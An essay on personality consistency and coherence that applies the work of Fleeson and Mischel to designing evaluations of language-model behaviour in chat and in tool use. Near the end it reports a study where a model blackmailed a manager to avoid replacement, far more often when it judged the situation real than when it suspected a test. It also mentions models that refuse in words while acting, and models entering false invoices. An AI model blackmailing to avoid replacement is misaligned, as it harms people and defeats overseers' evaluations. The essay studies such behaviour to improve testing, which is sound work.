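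Another problem with self-reports from everyday life is that people choose much of what they do with their time. Someone who spends every week in the same quiet office will have a stable mean for extraversion, but the office may be the cause. Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, dealt with both problems by bringing people into the laboratory. They had 97 people attend 20 one-hour sessions each, and 183 observers rated the participants' behaviour.

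Since the researchers controlled the surroundings, participants could not produce a stable distribution by choosing their own situations. The statistics of their distributions still correlated at around .80. Most of the variation in the observers' ratings was within people, so the large swings that participants reported in earlier studies were not only a product of self-report.

Fleeson and Law conclude that the consistency came from the people rather than the situations, which is a little too strong. Their figure is lower than the .9 from everyday life, and some of the difference may arise because people choose their everyday situations, although the two kinds of study differ in so many ways that the comparison proves little. People also change a situation by being in it. A lively participant makes the others livelier, and then has livelier company to respond to.

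An observer who has formed an impression of a participant will also tend to see it confirmed in the next session. This would make the ratings look more stable than the behaviour, so it can't explain why the observers saw so much variation. Differences in strictness between observers could explain some of it, if different observers rated the same person in different sessions. Still, the study is much stronger evidence than another set of self-reports would have been.

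### Whole trait theory

A distribution only summarises behaviour. Paul's is centred on 5.6, but it would be circular to say that this makes him talkative, because the distribution is just a count of how talkative he has been. A distribution also leaves out the situations, and *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* gives an idea of how much is lost. When Dutch and Italian students described themselves in a wide range of situations, differences between people, differences between situations, and the interaction between the two each accounted for about 12 per cent of the variance. In a later study of Dutch students that added reports from peers, differences between people and the interaction each accounted for about 20 per cent. So signatures mattered about as much as the differences in people's averages, but a density distribution mixes them into the spread with everything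 else that changes from moment to moment.

In *Whole Trait Theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) keep the density distribution as the descriptive part of a trait and argue that the Big Five also need an explanatory part. The two parts are separate but together form a whole trait. The explanatory part consists of social-cognitive mechanisms, which are processes involving beliefs, goals and interpretations, much like the units in CAPS. Fleeson and Jayawickreme end by calling on researchers to find out which of these mechanisms produce Big Five states.

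They sort the processes on the explanatory side into five groups:

- *Interpretive processes* determine what the person takes the situation to be, for example whether a colleague's silence means boredom or concentration.
- *Motivational processes* involve goals, wishes and fears. Someone who wants to make friends may act in an extraverted way in order to do so.
- *Stability-inducing processes*, such as habit, pull people back towards their usual level.
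- *Temporal processes* make a state depend on the clock or on earlier states, as when a person goes quiet after six hours of company.
- *Random processes* cover variation with no systematic cause.

Suppose Nora and Paul both join a table of strangers at a wedding. Paul assumes the strangers want to talk and would like to get to know them, so he acts at level 6. Nora assumes the same but has been talking since noon, so she stays at 3. Over hundreds of such moments, these processes build each person's distribution, and they can also change it. Jayawickreme, Fleeson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Personality Dynamics* that if acting extraverted brings new friends, the reward makes the person more likely to act that way again, and many such small changes may add up to a change in the trait.

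CAPS already includes goals and interpretations, but Jayawickreme and colleagues argue that CAPS and similar theories never engaged with the research on broad traits. Whole trait theory adds the claim that social-cognitive mechanisms produce the Big Five. As support, they cite Stephen Read and colleagues (2010), who built neural network models with one motivational system for approaching things and another for avoiding them. The models reproduced the structure of the Big Five and the way people's states change with the situation. Like the CAPS simulation, this shows that such a mechanism could work, but not that people have it.

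In *Situation-Based Contingencies Underlying Trait-Content Manifestation in Behavior* (2007), Fleeson asked participants to rate their own behaviour and features of their current situation, such as how friendly the other people were. The situation ratings predicted the behaviour ratings, and the relation between them differed from person to person. This extends the 2001 finding, which concerned time of day and the number of people present, to features with psychological meaning. The study has the same weakness as others in which people rate both the situation and themselves.

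The explanatory side of the theory currently has one group of processes for change, another for stability and a third for chance, so a psychologist could use it to explain almost any distribution after the fact. It is testable only when a psychologist specifies a mechanism and predicts a statistic from it. Fleeson did this when he predicted the spread of people's extraversion from their reactions to the time of day and the number of people present, and the theory needs more results like that one.

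The evidence also comes mostly from ordinary traits. In *Whole trait theory: Does it work for virtue?*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme write that support is accumulating at least for traits that are not obviously virtues. A mean suits talkativeness better than honesty. If an accountant embezzles once a year, the theft barely changes the mean or spread of his behaviour, even though it shows he is dishonest.

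### Spread near the ends of a scale

Honest people, and most people who rate their own agreeableness, score near the top of the scale, and there the spread runs into a mathematical limit. On a scale from 1 to 7, a person with mean *m* can have a standard deviation of at most

√((*m* − 1)(7 − *m*)),

which happens when they use only the two end points. The limit is 3 for a mean of 4, but 2.24 for a mean of 6 and 1.08 for a mean of 6.8. Someone whose average is 6.8 cannot be as variable as Nora, whatever they do.

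Baird, Le and Lucas pointed out in 2006 that the spread depends on the mean, so a stable spread could be a by-product of a stable mean rather than a separate characteristic. *How Stable, Really?* reports a sign of this in Fleeson and Gallagher's data, where spread correlated negatively with the level of the trait. One would expect that correlation if most people rate themselves above the middle of the scale, because a higher mean is then closer to the ceiling. Skew also depends on the mean. Paul's negative skew is partly due to his mean of 5.6, which leaves much more room on the scale below it than above.

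A rough calculation suggests that the mean alone does not explain why the spread is stable. If the spread depended only on a stable mean and chance, its stability would be about the square of its correlation with the mean. A correlation of −.5 would give a stability of .25. To reach the .75 that Fleeson often found, the correlation would have to be about −.87, which would make spread and mean almost the same measurement. Researchers should still remove the effect of the mean before they call one person more variable than another, especially for traits on which nearly everyone scores high.

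However, removing it may also remove something real. Jayawickreme and colleagues describe the Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation model, in which behaviour follows an S-shaped curve between a lower and an upper limit. For example, some people always flee from a threat, some never do, and others flee if the threat is big enough. People at the extremes vary less because the situation has little influence on them, and this would be true on a scale with any number of points.

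Baird raises a different doubt, that a wide spread might come from how a person habitually uses the rating scale. Some people like to answer 1 or 7, and others rarely leave the middle. In two studies, Baird found that people whose descriptions of their personality varied more across roles or over time also gave more varied answers about things unrelated to personality. Such a habit would be stable for months, so it would look just like a stable trait of being variable.

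A person's habitual way of using rating scales would also affect all the traits at once. Fleeson had predicted that spreads on different traits would not correlate strongly, reasoning that the cues for extraversion differ from the cues for, say, conscientiousness. Several studies that Baird cites found strong correlations instead, and a single factor could account for them. A scale-use habit would explain this, but so would a general sensitivity to social situations, which Mark Snyder proposed in 1974.

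Observed behaviour can help decide between these explanations. In a 1980 experiment described by Baird, Schneiderman asked people to play a teacher in an introverted way, in an extraverted way and naturally. Those who had described themselves as highly variable changed their observable behaviour the most. Fleeson and Law's observer reports provide similar evidence, because a participant's fondness for the number 7 can't influence what an observer writes down. So the habit probably inflates the self-report figures, but there also seems to be a real difference between people.

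Psychologists disagree about what it means when a person's behaviour varies a lot. Some think it shows that the person is good at adapting to their surroundings. Abraham Maslow and Carl Rogers thought that healthy people resist social pressure and follow their own direction, so they would see a lot of variation as a sign of immaturity. Fleeson asks whether variability shows flexibility or incoherence, and leaves the question open.

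## Deciding whether a stable pattern is also coherent

Fleeson's question about flexibility and incoherence cannot be answered from a behaviour distribution alone, because opposite if-then profiles can produce the same distribution. It helps to understand how profiles and distributions are related before asking what else a coherent character needs.

### How a profile produces a distribution

To get from a profile to a distribution, take how often each situation occurs, multiply it by the probability of the behaviour in that situation, and add up the results:

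Pr(behaviour) = Σ Pr(situation) × Pr(behaviour | situation).

The sum runs over all situations, and the vertical bar means "given". If a behaviour has several levels, such as extraversion from 1 to 7, the same sum gives the frequency of each level.

The invented figures below show how often three language models refuse a certain kind of request.

| Model | In chat | With tools | Overall, with tools half the time | Overall, with tools 80% of the time |
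| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 30% | 60% | 42% |
| B | 30% | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If customers use chat and tools equally, A refuses 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 of the requests, and so does B. Their profiles are opposite, but counting refusals alone would not distinguish them. If customers shift to tools 80 per cent of the time, A's rate falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, while B's rises to 0.78. Neither model has changed, but A would seem to have become laxer and B stricter.

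We can work out a model's profile from its overall refusal rates in two periods with different mixes of chat and tool requests. One rate isn't enough, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. If A refuses 60 per cent of requests in the first period and 42 per cent in the second, the only profile that fits both is 90 per cent in chat and 30 per cent with tools. But this assumes that the profile stayed the same, and a model that had become laxer could show the same drop.

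*Behavioral Landscapes and Change in Behavioral Landscapes* (2013) extends density distributions to two or more dimensions. If one dimension is the situation and another is the behaviour, the joint distribution contains the if-then profile, the mix of situations and the overall distribution of behaviour, so researchers don't have to choose between Mischel's description and Fleeson's.

### Total and contingent variability

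When chat and tools are used equally often, the three models also have the same total variability, a variance of 0.24 if a refusal counts as 1 and compliance as 0. For A and B, 0.09 of this comes from the difference between chat and tools, and the other 0.15 from variation within each setting. For C, all of it comes from variation within settings. Contingent variability is the part that depends on the setting.

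*Outlining a novel psychometric model of mental flexibility and affect dynamics* warns that someone whose behaviour varies widely between situations may be hard for others to predict, but this is true only if they don't know the person's profile. Someone who knows A's profile can guess that it will refuse in chat and comply with tools, and will be right 80 per cent of the time. The best guess about C is right only 60 per cent of the time, even though C behaves the same way in both settings.

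Beckmann, Birney and colleagues (2021), in *Personality dynamics at work*, measured both kinds of variability in 346 managers from Australian organisations. During set exercises on training courses spread over two years, the managers rated how conscientiously they were working, how tense or frustrated they felt (a measure of momentary neuroticism), and how difficult and urgent their task was. 200 of them also made the same ratings at work for three weeks.

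For total variability, Beckmann and colleagues divided each manager's standard deviation by the largest one possible for that manager's mean, which corrects for the ceiling problem. Such a correction can matter a great deal. In *Emotion regulation variability and flexibility in daily life show distinct associations*, variability in how people managed their emotions rose steeply with how much they managed them, with coefficients of about 0.9. For contingent variability, Beckmann and colleagues used the slope relating a manager's state to the task's demands.

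Total and contingent variability in conscientiousness were uncorrelated on the courses (r = −.06) but correlated at work (r = .43). For neuroticism, the correlations were .40 on the courses and .23 at work. So a manager's total variability is a poor guide to how much he adjusts to the task.

The two measures also gave different results across traits. Managers with high total variability in conscientiousness tended to have high total variability in neuroticism (.35 on the courses and .54 at work). There was no such link between their contingencies for the two traits (−.23 and .01). The rating habits that Baird worried about could explain the result for total variability. Neither kind of variability was very stable over the two years, with average correlations between courses of .17 to .29. Random error must have lowered these correlations, since the managers gave an average of only 19 reports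 over up to five courses.

Earlier studies reviewed by Beckmann and colleagues suggest that employees whose conscientiousness has high total variability perform worse, but that becoming more conscientious as tasks become more demanding can improve performance. In a single sample, Hardy and Segerstrom (2017) found that total variability in mood was associated with poorer health and well-being, while a patterned mood response to circumstances was associated with better psychological health.

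Knowing whether variability is contingent on the situation isn't enough to tell whether it is flexible or incoherent. A manager who gets more anxious whenever a task gets harder has a very regular contingency, but Beckmann and colleagues think it probably harms him. Variation that seems unrelated to the situation may also have a cause that nobody measured, such as poor sleep. Fleeson allows for this when he adds that variability might be a sign of neither flexibility nor incoherence. *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* points out that the link between variability and well-being appears with some measures of variability and not with others, so that link is also uncertain.

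### What a stable profile leaves open

A perfectly regular response to situations isn't enough for a coherent character. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees has a stable if-then profile, and the profile is distinctive if the other thermostats in the comparison have different settings. A man who condemns cheating when he is at dinner but cheats at the office also has a stable profile. So does a woman who always hums in lifts and always checks her restaurant bill twice, though the two habits are unrelated.

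Psychologists who measure coherence directly have to decide which of these cases to count as incoherent. Fournier, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Components and Correlates of Personality Coherence in Action, Agency, and Authorship*, define coherence as how far a person's characteristics are coordinated, unified and integrated. They point out that some measures treat incoherence as a lack of unity and others as conflict. The woman's habits lack unity but don't conflict, while the man's conduct conflicts with what he preaches.

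Fournier and colleagues studied 446 adults in midlife. They measured whether people's values, traits and behaviour towards others matched, whether their goals supported one another and met their psychological needs, and how well they told the story of their lives. People with coherent goals were no more likely than others to tell a coherent life story, though a match between values, traits and behaviour went with both. Since someone can be coherent in one respect and not in another, a single score would hide a good deal. Four separate criteria seem more useful for judging a stable profile:

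- *Reasons:* the behaviour follows features of the situation that the agent could give as reasons.
- *Extension:* the pattern also holds in new situations that have those features.
- *Self-account:* the pattern fits the agent's description of itself.
- *Absence of same-situation conflict:* the agent does not give two incompatible responses to one and the same situation.

### Reasons and new situations

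People readily look for the reasons behind an if-then pattern. *Incorporating If ... Then ... Personality Signatures in Person Perception* (Kammrath, Mendoza-Denton and Mischel, 2005) reports three studies of how observers judge personality. Observers associated trait words such as "friendly" and "shy" with characteristic if-then patterns. When they were told about someone's stable pattern, they used it to infer the person's motives, and the inferred motives then shaped their judgement of the person's traits.

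In Mischel's example, a bully is aggressive to people below him and friendly to people above him. Most observers would probably conclude that he cares about power. His opposite behaviours then look like a single policy, and observers can learn more about him from the contrast between them than from his average aggression.

So variable behaviour can look coherent to observers, but observers find motives very easily. People say that a thermostat "wants" to keep the room warm, and the woman who hums in lifts could probably invent a link between her habits if asked. A pattern may make sense to an observer even though the motive they infer played no part in producing it.

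A harder test is to apply the explanation to situations that nobody has looked at yet, because a real reason has consequences there too. If the bully wants the favour of powerful people, he should turn friendly when one of his victims becomes his boss. If he keeps bullying her, that explanation is wrong. The camp researchers made a similar assumption when they recorded situations by events such as teasing and warnings instead of by place.

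The same test could show that model A is more coherent than it looks. Suppose that, in both settings, A refuses 95 per cent of requests that mention a person who would be harmed, and 20 per cent of the others. If 14 out of 15 requests in chat mention such a person, but only 2 out of 15 with tools, then A refuses 90 per cent in chat and 30 per cent with tools, even though it follows the same rule in both. To check this, a researcher can give A tool tasks that all mention such a person. The refusal rate should rise to 95 per cent. If it stays near 30, the rule does not explain the profile.

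A failed prediction is less informative than a successful one, because the researcher may have picked the wrong feature, or the response may depend on a combination of features, as it often does in a CAPS network. But even a successful prediction about a new situation shows only that the regularity is real, not that there is a reason behind it, since a thermostat works just as well in a room it has never been in.

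Extension is a descriptive criterion, since the prediction either comes true or it doesn't. Whether something could be a reason is partly an evaluative question, and how evaluative it is depends on what "reason" means. In a weak sense, a feature is a reason if the agent can cite it and it actually guides the behaviour. A bully who admits that he picks on people because they are weak has a reason in this sense. In a strong sense, the feature must also justify the behaviour, and other people's weakness doesn't justify bullying them. The strong sense would make "coherent" mean nearly the same as "good" and rule out a coherent bad character by definition. Consistently ruthless people exist, so the weak sense is better here.

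Even in the weak sense, someone has to judge whether the setting could count as a reason. Tools act directly on the world, so an agent could sensibly give them as a reason for more caution, and that would explain B's profile. A reason for A's profile is harder to find, though A might assume that a firm has already checked the tasks it hands over.

### The agent's account of itself

Psychologists use the term self-concept differentiation for the tendency to see oneself as having different characteristics in different social roles. To measure it, they ask participants to rate how well the same traits describe them in each of several roles, such as student and friend. *Self-Complexity and Self-Concept Differentiation* explains that researchers then calculate how weakly the ratings correlate between roles, or how far apart they are. It also quotes Jack Block's description of someone without a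 coherent self as "an interpersonal chameleon, with no inner core of identity".

In *The Divided Self*, Donahue, Robins and colleagues (1993) found that high differentiation went with poor psychological adjustment in a sample of college students and a sample of middle-aged women. They took differentiation to be a sign of a fragmented self, whereas Kenneth Gergen had argued that specialised identities help people respond flexibly to what each role demands. *How Does Self-Concept Differentiation Work in Chinese Retirees* describes this dispute and supports Donahue and colleagues' view, citing studies linking differentiation to lower self-esteem and more anxiety and depression.

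*The divided self and psychological (mal) adjustment* (2013), a meta-analysis, also supports the fragmentation view overall, but it found a stronger link with poor adjustment in samples from more individualistic cultures. Part of the harm may therefore come from living among people who expect each person to be the same in every situation. *The Divided Self Revisited* tested 133 students and 31 psychiatric inpatients and found that adjustment was more closely related to self-concept clarity (how clear and settled people's beliefs about themselves are) than to differentiation.

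How authentic a person feels in a role may also matter. Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues (1997) found that students' Big Five traits varied across roles, and that how authentic they felt in each role predicted some of this variation. A student who is quiet at work because she feels she is playing a part differs from one who prefers to work quietly, but both get the same differentiation score.

None of these studies shows that a varied profile is incoherent. A judge who calls herself stern in court and playful at home is highly differentiated, but she may be right about both places. She meets the self-account criterion if her description is accurate. Measures that compare behaviour in a situation with general traits, like those that Fournier and colleagues discuss, have a similar drawback, because they favour people who act alike everywhere. A swindler may be content, so adjustment is not the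 same as coherence either.

It would also be unreasonable to demand a perfect match between an agent's self-description and its behaviour. Among the managers in *Personality dynamics at work*, questionnaire scores correlated with average states during the course exercises at only .28 for conscientiousness and .27 for neuroticism. Many people would fail a strict test, so an agent's mistakes about itself are stronger evidence of incoherence if they are unusually large or always flattering.

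Model A refuses these requests nine times out of ten in chat but three times out of ten with tools, so "I refuse these requests" describes it well only in chat. "I usually refuse these requests in chat and usually carry them out with tools" is accurate in both settings. If A gives the second description, it meets this criterion. Its conduct with tools is still just as worrying, in the same way that the man who cheats at the office would still be a cheat if he admitted it at dinner, though no longer a hypocrite.

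We can check whether a self-description fits the behaviour, at least when it is specific enough, but deciding how much a mismatch matters requires a value judgement. A patient woman who calls herself impatient is as wrong about herself as a hypocrite is, but few people would blame her for it.

### Same-situation conflict

A same-situation conflict occurs when someone responds in two incompatible ways in a single situation. For example, a man tells a caller that he never gives out his sister's address, then immediately reads it out. We can recognise the conflict without knowing how he behaves elsewhere. A language model has a same-situation conflict when it writes that it will not send an email while making the tool call that sends it, and researchers have recorded conflicts of this kind. An if-then profile can't reconcile the two responses by assigning them to different situations, because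 both occur in the same one.

An agent can respond unreliably from one occasion to the next and still be coherent. Since A refuses 30 per cent of requests with tools, it may refuse one on Monday and carry out an identical one on Tuesday, but its words and actions can still agree on each day. An agent may also refuse a request, learn from a tool's output that the request is harmless, and then carry it out. In that case it has responded to two different situations, because the new information changed the first one.

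Separate rates for words and actions don't show how often the two conflict. Suppose that over 100 tool tasks, a model refuses in words 50 times and carries out the request 70 times. At least 20 tasks contain both (50 + 70 − 100), but as many as 50 could. If it refuses in words 30 times and carries out the request 70 times, anywhere from 0 to 30 tasks could contain both. Researchers therefore have to compare words and actions task by task.

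Researchers also have to decide whether two responses are really incompatible. A guest who says "I really shouldn't" while taking a second slice of cake isn't refusing it. An assistant who declines to send a threatening letter but leaves a finished draft in the outbox is harder to judge. Mixed feelings don't make responses incompatible either. Someone may want both to help a friend and to keep a promise to someone else, but if she declines to help and does nothing further, her words and her action agree. Once it is clear what the responses mean, researchers can describe whether they conflict without evaluating them. Calling a conflict a fault is an evaluation, but it is easy to defend because other people rely on what an agent tells them it is doing.

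The hypocrite condemns cheating in one place and cheats in another, so he has no same-situation conflict. Both situations involve cheating, but a shared subject doesn't make them the same situation. If it did, a doctor who explains an illness differently to a child and to a colleague would be in conflict with herself. It is better to use "same-situation conflict" only for conflict within a single occasion, and to fault the hypocrite for his false account of himself.

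By this standard, a model that refuses to write a false invoice in chat but enters one when it has tools hasn't contradicted itself within a single situation, even if the two requests have the same wording. Its behaviour could be coherent if a reason explains the difference and predicts what the model does in new cases, and if the model describes itself accurately. If it refuses in words during the tool task and enters the invoice anyway, the difference between chat and tools can't explain the contradiction, because both the refusal and the entry happened in the tool task.

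## Setting up the test for a language model

In the summer camp study, each child was clearly one individual, and a warning on Tuesday was clearly a new occasion rather than a repeat of Monday's. Neither the individual nor the occasion is so obvious with a language model. To test whether the model with the false invoice has a stable profile, researchers must first decide what counts as the individual, which situations to use, which behaviour to record, what counts as a new occasion and which other models to include. Existing studies of personality in language models make these choices differently, and some of their results conflict for that reason.

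### What counts as the individual

Training a language model produces its weights, a large set of numbers that determine how likely each continuation of a text is. The weights stay the same while people use the model, so they are an obvious candidate for the individual whose consistency is tested. But people normally use the weights with a system prompt, so each combination of weights and prompt could also count as the individual. A third candidate is the model version that a company sells under a name, though the company can change what runs under that name.

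What counts as the individual matters a great deal in practice. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBench*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to four language models and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, which are software for building agents out of a model. Both frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the four models, so three of the six systems had the same weights. The researchers told each system that it was in a place, such as a bar or a workplace, and compared its answers with those it gave when no place was mentioned. On a scale that goes up to 60, conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points in GPT-4o-mini on its own, by about 4 to 6 in CAMEL, and by nearly 20 in AutoGen in several of the places. These results show one individual reacting in three very different ways if the weights alone define the individual, but three individuals if the instructions count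 too.

Yu and colleagues conclude that agentic systems are less stable than plain models. But the two agentic frameworks they tested only answered a questionnaire, so the result concerns the instructions and software around a model, not the effect of giving it tools.

Further training can also change the individual. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models later trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their Big Five answers varied about 40 per cent less. Two models with the same family name may therefore have quite different profiles.

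For the question about chat and tools, it is best to treat one fixed set of weights as the individual and the system prompt as part of the situation. If every prompt made a new individual, a chat assistant and an agent with different prompts would be two individuals, and differences between them would not count as inconsistency. A firm that always runs its customer-service bot with the same prompt can reasonably treat the weights and prompt together as the individual, because it only ever deals with that combination.

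### The model's own conduct and the people it plays

Many studies of "personality" in language models examine characters that researchers asked a model to play. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) applies whole trait theory to such characters. The researchers told a model to be high or low on one of the Big Five traits, and put each of the ten agents into four conversations with a neutral partner: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and consoling someone. The highly agreeable agent reached agreement in 20 per cent of the refund disputes and 90 per cent of the artwork decisions. The researchers argue that such differences are coherent adjustments to the situation, as they are in people, rather than inconsistency.

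The agreement rates don't support that strong a conclusion. The agent told to be disagreeable went from 0 to 70 per cent, the same increase as the agreeable one. Over all ten agents, the average rose from 7 to 65 per cent. Most of the change is therefore a normative situation effect, probably because it is harder to settle an angry dispute than to rank five artworks. Each agent's rates are also multiples of ten, which suggests as few as ten runs for each. To show what whole trait theory claims, the researchers would need a second set of runs in which each agent reproduced its distribution. Even that would show only that a model can play a consistent character, not that it has one of its own.

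Other studies ask a model to stand in for real people, for example to try out a survey before anyone pays for human respondents. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that a fixed written profile is inadequate for this, and prove that a simulation based on one cannot reproduce how a particular person departs from the typical reaction of similar people. But the proof assumes that the profile contains no information about those departures, so the conclusion follows almost directly. A profile that listed the person's own if-then patterns would violate that assumption. The result is about how well a model can imitate someone else. A model's own if-then profile doesn't have to match anybody's, and fixed weights can produce very different behaviour in different situations, just as a fixed CAPS network can.

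Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, call language models "state-blind". They gave three models questions about values, along with one of six psychological profiles of the user, and the replies hardly differed between profiles. A panicking student and a confident one would get much the same answer. This suggests that these models barely respond to one feature of a situation, the user's state of mind, but not, as the term might imply, that they behave the same way in every situation.

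### Splitting chat and tools into features

Measuring a model once in the chat setting and once in the agentic setting, then repeating both measurements, can't show whether its profile is stable. Two profiles over only two situations always correlate at +1 or −1, unless one of them is flat, in which case the correlation is undefined.

Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of requests in chat and 30 per cent with tools. In a second sample it refuses 62 and 60 per cent. The correlation between the two profiles is +1, because both go down from chat to tools, although the difference has shrunk from 60 points to 2. If the second sample had been 60 and 62 per cent, the correlation would have been −1. A model with no pattern would get +1 half the time, so one model's correlation can't establish that it has a stable pattern. Averaged over many models, such correlations still show how often the difference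 kept its direction.

Comparing only two settings is also a problem because they differ in many ways at once. If a model refuses in chat but complies when it has tools, any of the features below could be the cause.

| Feature | Typical of chat | Typical of agentic work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | The model can only write text | The model can call tools |
| Consequences | A person decides whether to use the text | The output takes effect at once |
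| Human between steps | A person reads every reply | Nobody looks until the task is finished |
| Operator instructions | Be helpful and polite | Complete every task on the list |
| Length | The request comes first | The request comes after many other steps |
| Signs of being tested | Depends on the request | Depends on how realistic the files and names are |

The solution is to cross the features, which means testing every combination of their levels. A researcher could cross tools, human approval, operator instructions and signs of being tested, while keeping length and consequences constant. With two levels each, these four features give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 situations. Some combinations look odd but are easy to build. For example, if the model has no tools and no human between steps, software can include each reply in the next prompt.

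Eight of the 16 situations then have tools and eight don't, and the two groups are otherwise identical. The average difference between them is the effect of the tools. With 20 runs per situation, the refusal rate for a single situation has a standard error of about 11 percentage points (if the true rate is near 50 per cent), but the effect of the tools has a standard error of only about 6, because all 320 runs contribute to it. The profile is also long enough to correlate with another profile. Two profiles of pure noise over 16 situations would correlate at .43 or more only about one time in twenty, so chance is much less likely to produce a high correlation than with the camp's five situations.

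Crossing also shows whether the effect of one feature depends on another. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) crossed six personality conditions (an instruction for each of the Big Five traits, and no instruction) with three roles (chat partner, salesperson and customer) and three styles (emotional, rational and unspecified). GPT-5.2 produced 20 dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese for each of the 54 combinations, or 1,080 in each language. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated the personality expressed in the dialogues. The table gives the estimated share of the variance in the English ratings that came from the relevant personality instruction, the role, and the interaction between them.

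| Rated trait | Instruction | Role | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | .25 | .42 | .12 |
| Conscientiousness | .13 | .17 | .20 |
| Extraversion | .29 | .25 | .00 |
| Agreeableness | .05 | .08 | .02 |

For conscientiousness, the interaction between the personality instruction and the role accounted for more than either did alone, so the instruction's effect depended heavily on the role. A study that varied only one of them at a time would have missed this. For extraversion there was no interaction, so the two effects added up. Even without a personality instruction, the model seemed more conscientious as a salesperson or customer and more open as a chat partner. This part of the study does concern the model's default behaviour, although only in conversation. The roles also differ in several ways at once, because a salesperson has a goal, a topic and a different kind of partner.

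Features nobody would think to put on the list can matter too. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 short stories and pictures with no bearing on a moral question, such as a description of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, and placed them before questions from three sets of moral problems. In cases with one clearly right action, a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, was on average over 30 per cent less likely to choose it after an unpleasant story.

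Neutral and pleasant stories also lowered the probability. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered it by an average of at most a little over 10 per cent in any of the models. Much of the effect therefore came from having extra text in the prompt, whatever it said. Three of the four models were small, and for the fourth, GPT-4.1, the effect of unpleasant stories was not significant on two of the three sets of problems. The finding still matters when comparing chat with agentic work, because an agent's prompt is full of tool descriptions and earlier results. A fair chat version should contain about the same amount of text.

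A crossed design suits Mischel and Shoda's test better than Fleeson's. Each of the 16 situations appears equally often, while in real use some may be common and others rare. To estimate a model's density distribution, researchers must either take a random sample of its actual work or weight the 16 results by how often each situation occurs in practice.

### Signs of being tested

Models sometimes write in their reasoning, before they answer, that the situation looks like a test. This can distort any comparison between settings, because the test may be easier to recognise in one setting than in the other.

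Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of requests when it recognises a test and 40 per cent when it doesn't, whether or not it has tools. If it recognises 80 per cent of the chat requests as tests, it will refuse 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84 per cent of them. If it recognises only 20 per cent of the tool tasks as tests, it will refuse 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 40 = 51 per cent. The researcher would find a 33-point difference between chat and tools in every new sample. The if-then profile would be stable, but the difference would come from how often the model recognised a test, not from the tools.

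The invented numbers are not extreme. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), Claude Opus 4 worked as an email agent that could use a manager's secret to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed the manager in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote but did not control what it wrote, so whatever made it more likely to mention a test in some runs may also have made it behave better. The result is a strong reason to worry about test recognition, but it does not show how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

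To measure the effect, researchers have to vary signs of testing as one of the crossed features. They could give half the tasks plausible company names, ordinary clutter and believable dates, and the other half obvious placeholders. They should also check whether the change worked, for example by asking the model in separate runs how likely each task is to be a test. Counting how often the model mentions tests in its reasoning is not enough, since it may respond to the signs without writing about them. If the difference between chat and tools is the same with and without the signs, recognizing the test probably doesn't explain it.

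### Which behaviour to record

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to measure a model's personality, and with people it works reasonably well. With models, there is good reason to doubt it. The second part of *The Personality Illusion* tested whether the self-descriptions of 12 instruction-trained models predicted what the models did in tasks adapted from psychology:

- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some cards won points and others lost them.
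- For social bias, it matched names from different social groups with positive and negative words.
- For honesty, it stated its confidence in its answers to factual questions, then stated it again on review.
- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

Only about 24 per cent of the links between a self-described trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction expected from studies of people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, with 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3-235B, though only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance.

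The method may partly explain this poor result. Psychologists find such links by comparing different people. Here, the researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each language model's repeated answers. Instruction-trained models describe themselves in much the same way each time, so there was little variation from which to predict behaviour. A model may also have a stable link between self-description and behaviour that differs from the human one, and the researchers would count this as a failure.

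Another experiment in the same paper avoids the first problem by deliberately producing a large difference in self-description. When the researchers told models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as far more agreeable but gave in to the user's opinion barely more often than before. Han, Kwon and Gratch, however, found that personality instructions changed behaviour substantially. In the refund dispute, their agreeable agent had given up over 40 per cent of its claim by the end, while their disagreeable agent had given up less than 10 per cent for most of the conversation.

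The two results can be reconciled because the papers made different comparisons. *The Personality Illusion* compared agreeable agents with ordinary ones, and ordinary chat models are already quite agreeable. Han, Kwon and Gratch compared agreeable agents with agents they had told to be argumentative, harsh and hostile, which comes close to telling them not to concede. So instructions can change behaviour, but a change in the questionnaire score doesn't show that behaviour has changed.

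PTCBench illustrates another weakness of questionnaires. It contains 39,240 records of questionnaire answers, many given after the model was told that it was in a particular place or had gone through a particular life event. When told it had divorced, GPT-4o-mini scored 11.6 points higher on neuroticism and 10.3 points lower on extraversion. Since a language model can't get divorced, it most plausibly answered as a recently divorced person would. If so, the result is about imagined people, not the model's own conduct.

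Researchers should therefore record what the model does with a request. The behaviour has to be possible in every situation, so it must be defined carefully if the model has tools in some situations and not in others. A model without tools can't enter a false invoice in the accounts, but it can write one. Defining the behaviour as producing the false invoice in whatever form the situation allows covers both cases. For each run, the researcher should note separately whether the model refused in words and whether it produced the invoice, to show any conflict between the two in the same situation.

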